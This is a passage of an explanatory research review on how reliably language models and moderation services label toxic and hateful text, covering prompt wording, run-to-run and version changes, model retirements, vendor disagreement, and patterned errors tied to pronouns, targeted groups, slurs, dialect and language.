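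These figures may understate what a good prompt can achieve today. The models are older than Sol and Luna, and some of the labels counted as errors may reflect mistakes in the human labels, which no prompt should be expected to reproduce. But a prompt that corrects many errors can also introduce many. When Mistral Small was given a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, it corrected 73.7% of its errors, but 21% of its correct labels became wrong. Its accuracy without a definition was 78%, so at these rates the definition would correct about 162 labels per 1,000 texts and make about 164 correct labels wrong.

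The choice of model may matter as well. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a text toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models with a closer explanation tended to label that dataset more accurately, though the correlation was moderate (0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs, after allowing for some datasets being harder than others). This check needs no labelled texts, so it could help a platform shortlist models.

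Another proposal is to run several prompts and take a majority vote, but the gains so far are small. Salinas and Morstatter's vote over different output formats raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79.6% for the best single format to 79.9%. Morbidoni and Sarra's vote over four versions of a prompt raised F1 from 0.51 for the best version to 0.53. Voting can help when prompts disagree, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share. In the made-up example above, prompts A and B mislabel the same 140 comments, so all 140 would still be wrong if the analyst added a third prompt and took the majority. Every extra prompt also adds to the cost.

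Using several prompts makes it easier to see how much a result depends on the wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls it "methodologically dangerous" for social scientists to rely on a single prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses at least five versions of the prompt for each task to see whether a study's conclusions change.

Different prompts can produce similar labels that are still wrong, however. The precision and recall for Morbidoni and Sarra's seven questions imply that GPT-3.5 flagged between 15% and 24% of the posts as misogynistic, depending on the question. Experts had flagged only 10%, so even the lowest count was about 50% too high.

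## Do the labels stay the same across runs, versions and vendors?

Few labels change when a model labels the same texts twice. In one test on 60,668 news comments, 2.4% of the labels changed on the second run. A new version of a model can change many more labels, often because it flags more or fewer texts overall. Systems from different companies also give different labels for some whole groups of targets.

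### The same request twice

Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the 60,668 comments, then label them again in a later batch. The label changed for about 1,450 comments, with a kappa of 0.93 between the two sets. These changes moved the study's main estimate, how much toxicity rises with each level of replies, by only 0.02 percentage points. In Haiku's labels for the full 1.25 million comments, the rise was 0.93 points per level.

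Consistent labels can still be wrong. Haiku labeled 22% of the news comments toxic, while the crowd raters labeled only 7.6% toxic. Kappa between runs was 0.93, so the second run must have repeated most of the false positives.

Some of the flips probably come from deliberate randomness. The software divides the model's score for each possible next token by a setting called temperature, turns the results into probabilities with the same formula that a fine-tuned classifier uses, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If "toxic" scores one point higher than "not toxic" and no other token matters, the answer is "toxic" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score.

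When a model samples its labels, borderline texts account for most of the flips between runs. If the model labels a text "toxic" with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 2% for p = 0.99. A flip rate of about 2.4% would result if one comment in twenty had p = 0.5 and the other labels never changed.

Analysts usually set the temperature to zero to keep labels from changing between runs, but they can't with the newest Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed the setting from its API (the interface programs use to reach the model) in October 2026. Older versions of the API already reject any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models, which include Haiku 5.5.

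### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and when the top two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is higher.

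The order changes because a vendor's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server splits up the sums. Batch size varies with the load on the server, so the same comment can get a different label at a busy hour. The company Thinking Machines Lab, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), argued that this varying load is the main cause, not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which had been a common explanation.

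Caching can have a similar effect. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a moderator's instructions, the server can store its calculations for that text and reuse them. It then computes fewer tokens at once, which again changes the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone to rule out batching. It reports that quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer digits to save memory, amplifies the effect.

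These differences matter little for clear cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities across processors and batch sizes was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This variation has only one chance to change the label when a model answers with a single letter, but many more when it reasons in writing first, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument.

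A model can be run in a mode that always does the sums in the same order, which removes the variation but slows the model down. LMSYS added such a mode to SGLang, its free program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs such a mode can slow every other request in its batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this is why companies mostly use these modes for debugging and verification. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can more easily accept the delay.

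Some vendors offer a partial remedy. Cohere lets users fix the "seed" of the random draw so that the same request returns the same text, but warns in its *predictable outputs* guide that model updates may invalidate the seed.

How much the labels vary between runs also depends on the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had seven open models label 100 texts from each of 14 studies, repeating each label ten times at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed their labels most often, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models were much more stable. For some models, the texts with unstable labels tended to be the ones on which human annotators disagreed. In those cases, repeated runs can help an analyst choose texts for human review, but they help little when a model rarely changes its labels.

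### GPT-3.5 and its updates

Companies often sell a series of models under one general name. Each dated, fixed version is called a snapshot, and the general name is an alias that points to the current snapshot. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how updates to early commercial models affected toxicity labels. They compared five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on 1,000 news comments, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, of which 74 were toxic.

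They tried four prompts at a temperature of zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a prompt that described toxic comments in detail and for a short prompt with two labelled examples.

| Model | Release | News, detailed prompt | News, two examples | GitHub, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 64.4 |
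| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | 91.5 | 73.3 | 86.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | June 2023 | 92.8 | 77.4 | 85.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| Never flags | | 95.9 | 95.9 | 57.5 |

Ma and colleagues treated every pair of models as a possible update, and the newer model was less accurate in 58.8% of the comparisons. They suspect that a change in training method explains why the newer of the two text-davinci models was more accurate on the news comments but less accurate on GitHub. A model that simply flagged fewer texts would produce the same pattern, because flagging less raises accuracy where toxicity is rare and lowers it where toxicity is common.

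The last update in the table probably made the model flag more comments as toxic. With the detailed prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct mislabelled 267 of the 1,000 news comments. At most 41 of these errors can be missed toxic comments, so at least 226 were false alarms. Text-davinci-003 had made only 62 errors in total with the same prompt.

An update could also help one prompt and harm another. Between snapshots 0301 and 0613 of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the news comments rose by four points with the two examples but fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the shortest prompt. Developers who used the name gpt-3.5-turbo received this change without choosing it, and the best wording for one snapshot might not be the best for the next.

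Across all the updates, 10.9% of individual labels went from right to wrong. On GitHub, 90% of these new errors were toxic discussions that the newer model missed, and severe cases were over-represented among them. To measure confidence, Ma and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. For 63.8% of the labels that became wrong, all 20 answers were the same. Repeated runs therefore don't reliably show which labels an update will change.

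### A stricter threshold for hate

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest example for hate speech. They repeated a published method for detecting waves of hateful tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the storming of the US Capitol, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The method extracts new insults and targets from earlier tweets in each wave, adds them to the prompt, and has the model answer a series of questions before it classifies a later tweet as hateful or not. The original paper named its model only as "GPT-4", so Evertz and colleagues ran the method with three snapshots that could fit that name.

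The first three columns of figures are their results. The last column can be calculated from those three because together they imply that 37.5% of the test tweets were hateful by the gold label.

| Snapshot | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 35% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% | 26% |

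A researcher counting hate speech in the same tweets with the same prompt would have found more than twice as much using the first snapshot as using the second.

Evertz and colleagues attribute the gap to gpt-4.1's stricter threshold for hate. In one tweet, the writer swears at someone for being unvaccinated. The annotators had labelled it as hate, and so did gpt-4-0613, which treated opponents of vaccination as a group under attack. gpt-4.1 classified the tweet as insulting and toxic, but not as hate against an identity, because it did not incite hatred or violence. Many published definitions of hate would support gpt-4.1's label, since they do not protect people for their views on vaccines.

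A stricter threshold would explain gpt-4-0125-preview's results well, because the model wrongly flagged very few tweets. It explains gpt-4.1's results less well, because that model found far fewer hateful tweets than gpt-4-0613 but its precision was only one point higher. gpt-4.1 may also have been slightly worse at separating hateful tweets from the rest with this prompt, which the original researchers wrote for an older model. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably correct the difference.

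Readers can't account for such differences unless they know which snapshot a study used. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 53 did not identify the model precisely and that none discussed the problem. For an open model, a precise description includes the level of quantisation.

### Newer models and pinned snapshots

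The 2026 evidence on successive models comes mostly from other tasks. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several models grade student essays and compared each with its successor. Updates changed how severely the models graded in all five comparisons and clearly changed how well they agreed with human graders in four. The researchers had predicted that only severity would change. Agreement rose by about 0.04 on a scale similar to kappa from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by about 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. The shifts had no common direction, even within one company, so a user can't correct for the next update by extrapolating from the last.

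Requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias prevents most of these changes, but perhaps not all. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's answers to moral questions changed between June and August, even though the same snapshot was requested both times. One measured bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model also changed how often it reasoned before answering, which suggests that the vendor had altered something in the surrounding system. A single overall score could easily hide a change like this. The paper recommends recording the dates of data collection and some reference answers as well as the model's name.

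### Retirement dates

Companies eventually shut down old snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives a shutdown date of 26 March 2026 for gpt-4-0125-preview and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613. Nobody has therefore been able to repeat Evertz and colleagues' full comparison through OpenAI's public API since March. The last of their three snapshots, GPT-4.1, shuts down on 14 January 2027. GPT-5-mini, which Becker and colleagues and Su and colleagues used to label hate speech in 2026, shuts down on 11 December 2026.

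Vendors differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but says it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days and says it will not retire Haiku 5.5 before 7 October 2027. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the models' parameters and hopes to make past models available again eventually.

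According to Google Cloud's *model versions* page, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, so users don't need to do anything when a snapshot is retired. This is convenient for a chatbot, but a study that labels posts month by month through the alias could report a rise in toxicity that was caused by the change of model.

### Perspective's silent retraining

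Perspective API's labels for the same text have changed over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that developers use to test whether a language model continues them in a toxic way. Perspective rated 21,744 of the openings toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

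The retraining also affected published rankings. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had scored each model's text with Perspective when it added that model. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text for all 37 models at once. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic text fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

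The same problem arose in research papers when researchers copied older scores for rival methods instead of rescoring them. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, a few months after its publication. Its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text had not changed. The older methods' scores improved too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the published results.

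The retrained Perspective may well have been more accurate, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language were a good reason to retrain it. To detect unannounced changes, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that anyone who maintains a ranking keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, all the older models need rescoring. Rescoring is possible only while Perspective is available, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets before it closes.

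### The same sentences, seven systems

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares vendors on more than 1.3 million English sentences built from interchangeable parts. Of these, 958,500 are hateful and the rest are positive or neutral. A hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and continues with one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most also end with one of 70 incitements, which range from mild calls for exclusion to explicit calls for harm. The researchers generated every combination, so each group appears with the same 7,668 attacks, and any difference in how a system scores two groups must come from the words used to name them.

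The groups include races, religions and sexual orientations, but also occupations, political affiliations and people with particular interests, such as animal rights activists. Some groups are named with slurs as well as neutral terms.

Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Their prompt contained no definition of hate speech and no examples, and the temperature was set to zero where possible. The other three were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective, whose toxicity score the researchers treated as a score for hate.

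On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. Mistral Large averaged 0.797, GPT-4o 0.569, and the other three systems between 0.583 and 0.714. These averages somewhat exaggerate the practical differences, because the same score does not mean the same thing in every system. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences scoring above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged them from about 0.40.

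Differences in scale can't explain why the systems rank the groups differently. The table gives average scores for the same attacks on two of the groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

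OpenAI's endpoint has the lowest score of the six for attacks on "woke people" and the second highest for attacks on Christians. Many definitions of hate speech protect religion but not political opinion, and the endpoint may have learned such a rule. Mistral's endpoint scores attacks on the two groups almost alike.

The pattern also holds in the averages across all seven systems, where attacks scored 0.822 when they targeted a sexual orientation and 0.786 for race, but only 0.557 for level of education and 0.500 for interest groups. Scores also varied more for education, class and interest groups. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

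The general language models also gave a yes/no answer, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" depended on the group mentioned in the sentence. For Claude and GPT-4o, this threshold was close to zero for the most severe slurs, so they called nearly every sentence with these words hateful. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A platform that applied one cut-off to the scores would get different results from one that used the yes/no answers.

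### Slurs in friendly sentences

The systems disagreed most on the positive sentences. When these contained no slurs, most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Scores depended heavily on the group. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Mistral's endpoint seems to base its score on the group, and OpenAI's on the wording. Praise of these groups attacks nobody directly, but many platforms would want to remove it.

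Fasching and Lelkes also put slurs into friendly sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. These scores fit different policies, and neither system had been told which to apply. High scores make sense if a slur demeans people in any context, while low scores suit a platform that does not want to punish people for using a reclaimed slur about their own group.

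The experiment has no human labels, so it can show only that the systems disagree, not which is right. The sentences are also artificial, and disagreement could be larger or smaller on real posts, which contain jokes, coded language and references to earlier posts. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which makes its averages less certain. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Fasching and Lelkes have since begun to compare the systems with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

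Yue and Vance's news comments already allow such a comparison for toxicity. Given the same question and definitions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of the smaller sample, close to Haiku's 22%, while Qwen2.5-7B flagged more than half of all comments at a threshold of 0.5. All three models flagged far more than the crowd raters, and the choice of model alone could more than double the measured rate.

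## Which texts and which speakers are mislabelled most?

Language models mislabel some kinds of text far more often than others. Claude Haiku 5.5 flags about half of the harmless news comments that say "you" four or more times. Some recent models fail to detect hostility in a sentence about women but detect it when the same sentence names another group. Older models often label reclaimed slurs as abuse. Studies disagree on how much dialect affects the labels and whose views the labels match.

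### Why patterned errors do more harm

Suppose two forums each have 1,000 comments, 100 of which are toxic. A model that finds 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 170 comments on each forum. It overstates toxicity but correctly shows no difference between the forums. Now suppose the model wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments on one forum and 15% on the other, perhaps because people on the second forum write in a different style. It makes the same total number of errors, but it flags 125 comments on one forum and 215 on the other. An analyst would conclude that the second forum is much more toxic, and labelling more comments would make the analyst more confident in that mistake.

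Errors that follow a pattern are also harder on the people they affect. If a platform wrongly removes 1% of posts at random, most users lose a post occasionally. If the same number of wrongful removals all fall on people who write in one dialect, those people lose posts much more often.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance document one such error in detail, using their 1.25 million news comments. Haiku labels "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The table shows how often four labellers flag non-toxic comments, by the number of second-person words ("you", "your", "yourself" and so on) they contain.

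| Labeller | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Detoxify's rates are low partly because Yue and Vance set its threshold so that it flagged as many comments as the human raters did. They did the same for seven language models, including Haiku and Sonnet. All seven flagged non-toxic comments 3.3 to 5.1 times as often when the comments had four or more second-person words as when they had none.

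Longer comments contain more second-person words, but Haiku's error rate rises with the number of these words even among comments of similar length. Some of the comments it flags are rude, such as "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic but many readers would. Such cases are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Among comments in which no rater found anything wrong, Haiku still flagged 42.9% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 8.3% of those with none.

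### A trend that human labels do not show

Haiku is more likely to flag comments that contain second-person words such as "you", which people tend to use when replying to each other. Among non-toxic news comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. By Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore appears to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, whereas by the human labels it falls by 0.12 points. Over five levels, Haiku's trend adds 4.7 points, though only 7.6% of comments in the collection are toxic. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's trend was almost identical to the human one.

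They also proved a formula for how labelling errors change a trend like this:

measured trend = (TPR − FPR) × true trend + S_FP + S_TP

TPR is the true-positive rate, or recall, and FPR is the false-positive rate. S_FP is the part of the trend that comes from false alarms varying with depth. It is positive if false alarms are more common deep in a thread, and zero if they are unrelated to depth. S_TP is the equivalent for toxic comments that the model correctly flags.

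The formula follows from how a trend line is fitted. The line's slope is a weighted sum, Σ w_i Y_i, where Y_i is 1 if the model flags comment i and 0 if it does not. The weight w_i is positive for comments deeper than average and negative for shallower ones. Y_i equals TPR plus a deviation for a toxic comment and FPR plus a deviation for a non-toxic one. The weighted deviations sum to S_TP over the toxic comments and S_FP over the non-toxic ones. Because the weights of all comments sum to zero, the remaining terms equal (TPR − FPR) times the slope of the human labels.

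Errors unrelated to depth can only shrink a trend, as long as the model flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. In a 5% sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others, a difference of 46 percentage points. If these error rates had not varied with depth, they would have shrunk the true trend of −0.12 to about −0.06. Haiku's measured trend is +0.93 because false alarms that increase with depth add about 0.95 and correct flags add about 0.04.

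A model can agree well with human labels and still produce a false trend. In a constructed example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth of a thread, from 0 to 6. A model detects 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of the thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. Its kappa is 0.58, well above the 0.43 of a single human rater, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level. In their real data, models with a higher kappa usually distorted the trend less. However, when all seven language models flagged as many comments as the raters did, the two Claude models had the highest kappa and distorted the trend most.

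The error affects other conclusions too. The toxic share of a thread rises by 0.15 points each time the thread doubles in length according to the human labels, but by 1.93 points according to Haiku's. The human labels show clearly which news site is more toxic in 74 pairs of sites, and Haiku's labels reverse the order in 16 of them.

### Rewriting the pronouns and adding context

Comments that say "you" may differ from others in many ways, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns, using a fixed rule to turn "you" into "they" or "them" in 24,116 comments. They had the models label both versions. The change removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the human trend, and 73% of the gap for Sonnet. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies at least two levels down raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

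A fixed rule can produce odd sentences, so Sonnet also paraphrased harmless replies while keeping their tone. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Removing the pronouns before labelling would not be a good remedy, though, because in a sample of toxic comments that contained "you", the rewriting lowered the share that Haiku caught from 74% to 65%.

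Haiku's false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when it saw the comment being answered, even though that comment could have shown that "you" was simply part of a reply. By contrast, human raters who saw the earlier comment called only 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who had not seen it. When Haiku saw the earlier comment, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of its false rise on replies where either comment addressed someone, so Haiku may also be reacting to the back-and-forth of an argument.

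Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not help either. It increased the false rise by 0.26 points per level, and letting the model reason at length increased it by 0.83.

The error is smaller outside news. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's talk pages, using a question suited to each collection, such as whether a comment was hate speech. Haiku flagged harmless comments more often when they contained a second-person word, by 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points, compared with 16.9 points for news. There was no such gap in conversations between people and chatbots. On most of these forums the error was too small to create a false rise, and Haiku mainly understated real trends. In one set of Reddit conversations, for example, hate speech fell by 2.52 points per level in the human labels but by only 1.19 in Haiku's.

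### Hostility towards women

Researchers can test whether a model treats groups differently by changing only the group named in a sentence. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 templates from HateCheck, each of which has versions for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They tested four recent models from Chinese companies. For each template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six, then averaged the differences.

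All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones) above 0.95 on HateCheck overall. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women. A researcher who used Hy4 to compare groups would underestimate how much hate speech women receive.

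Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, and its explanation was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed the version about women. A model's explanation may not describe how it produced the label, but a moderator reading these explanations would see two standards. Whether dislike of "women like you" is hate speech is debatable, but the answer should be the same for both groups.

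Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition does not list immigration status, and some explanations mentioned this omission.

The models generally detected abuse of individuals, but they sometimes mislabelled it as hate speech. All four wrongly labelled the same 26 HateCheck sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of a person or of an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage," which HateCheck does not count as hate speech.

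### Identity terms, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs

Older classifiers often treated the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. This can happen when words such as "gay" appear disproportionately often in abusive training examples (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026). In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" and flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

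Wang and Song found much less of this in prompted models. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. However, 8 of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On templates that exist for every group, the gap was 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Both findings may be right, because most of the commercial services are not general language models that follow a prompt.

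Counterspeech, which quotes or describes hate to oppose it, still causes errors. MiniMax M3.1 Flash mislabelled 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations correctly identified the quotation but still treated the quoted words as objectionable. These errors were spread evenly across groups, so they would not distort comparisons between them, but they could lead a platform to remove posts that oppose hate.

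Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of affection between members of the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective API, on 300 posts from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). A third of the posts contained a slur against Black people, another third a slur against gay people, and the rest a slur against women. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

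The systems' agreement with the majority of these annotators was close to chance, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, the best system had a kappa of 0.04 and nearly all the others were below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than almost every system tested.

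The annotators had an advantage because they were told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually cannot know from the text. The general models tested, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are also old, and current ones may do better.

Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two other systems improved, but Llama 3 and one other model got worse. Changing the policy in the prompt of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, to allow reclaimed language raised its F1 on reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Part of the gain therefore came from more leniency towards all posts with slurs, which could let real abuse through.

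### Dialect and the speaker's ethnicity

Research on older classifiers found large differences between dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises work from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. It also cites Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Such classifiers are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a small trained model, gave African-American English text an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of Standard American English text.

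Prompted models may pass on a similar bias. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt increased the rate at which these tweets were flagged. Some of the bias may have come from training the classifiers rather than from the models' labels.

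*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted models on 3,000 English sentences, 600 of them hateful. One version introduced each sentence with the speaker's ethnicity, as in "The Indian person said". In another, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in the dialect of a British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American speaker. The table shows the share of labels that changed, as a range across the five ethnicities.

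| Model | Ethnicity stated | Dialect changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |

Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" with African-American or Jamaican markers than with the others. But many labels changed from "hateful" to "not hateful", and the British dialect changed GPT-4 Turbo's labels more often (10.5%) than the African-American one (8.5%).

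Some labels changed because the rewriting changed the meaning. In one example, a threat to shoot children became a milder British complaint that "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" would sort them out. Llama 3 8B also returned a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence in 372 of 15,000 cases. If those refusals stayed in the data, correctly labelling them "not hateful" would have counted as a change whenever the original was hateful. The figures for dialect therefore probably overstate the models' sensitivity to it. Stating the ethnicity is a cleaner test because it leaves the sentence intact, and the larger models changed few labels in that test.

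Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, got a more reassuring result from three small open models and 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. They translated or rewrote the same statements into each variety and asked the models to rate their toxicity from 1 to 5. Accuracy differed between a dialect and the standard variety by about four percentage points on average, and the standard variety did not always score highest. However, accuracy can stay the same while many individual labels change, so this result is compatible with the changes Malik and colleagues found. Disagreement with human labels was a much bigger problem, since the models matched them only about half the time.

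### Languages other than English

Faisal and colleagues found that the models did worse in languages with less text available for training, such as Kurdish and the Sotho-Tswana languages of southern Africa. The models' average score for consistency between languages was 99.4%, which corresponds to a standard deviation in accuracy of nearly eight percentage points between languages. The score is high because it is 1 minus the variance of the accuracies, and variance is a small number even when accuracies differ noticeably.

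Small open models do especially badly on Urdu written in Latin letters. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), four of them had F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.56 without training for the task. Their best accuracy was 74%. The results imply that about 82% of the texts belong to one class, so always choosing that class would have been more accurate than any of the models.

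Slurs are particularly hard to classify across languages because they rarely have a direct equivalent. Edman and colleagues trained their model, HIPPO, on English datasets and tested it on versions of HateCheck in other languages. It did poorly on slurs but was nearly perfect on harmless sentences. A platform that used such a model worldwide would rarely remove innocent posts, but it would protect people who speak languages other than English less well from abuse.

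Translating a post into English before classifying it may help. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) cites a 2024 study of three South Asian languages in which translation worked better than prompting in the original language. It also cites work on eight languages in which the best prompt varied by language, so a prompt chosen on English posts may be a poor choice for other languages.

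These results are little evidence of how the leading commercial models perform. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, did slightly better than a trained model at recognising sexism in Arabic comments. A platform would need human labels in each of its languages to know whether such results hold there.

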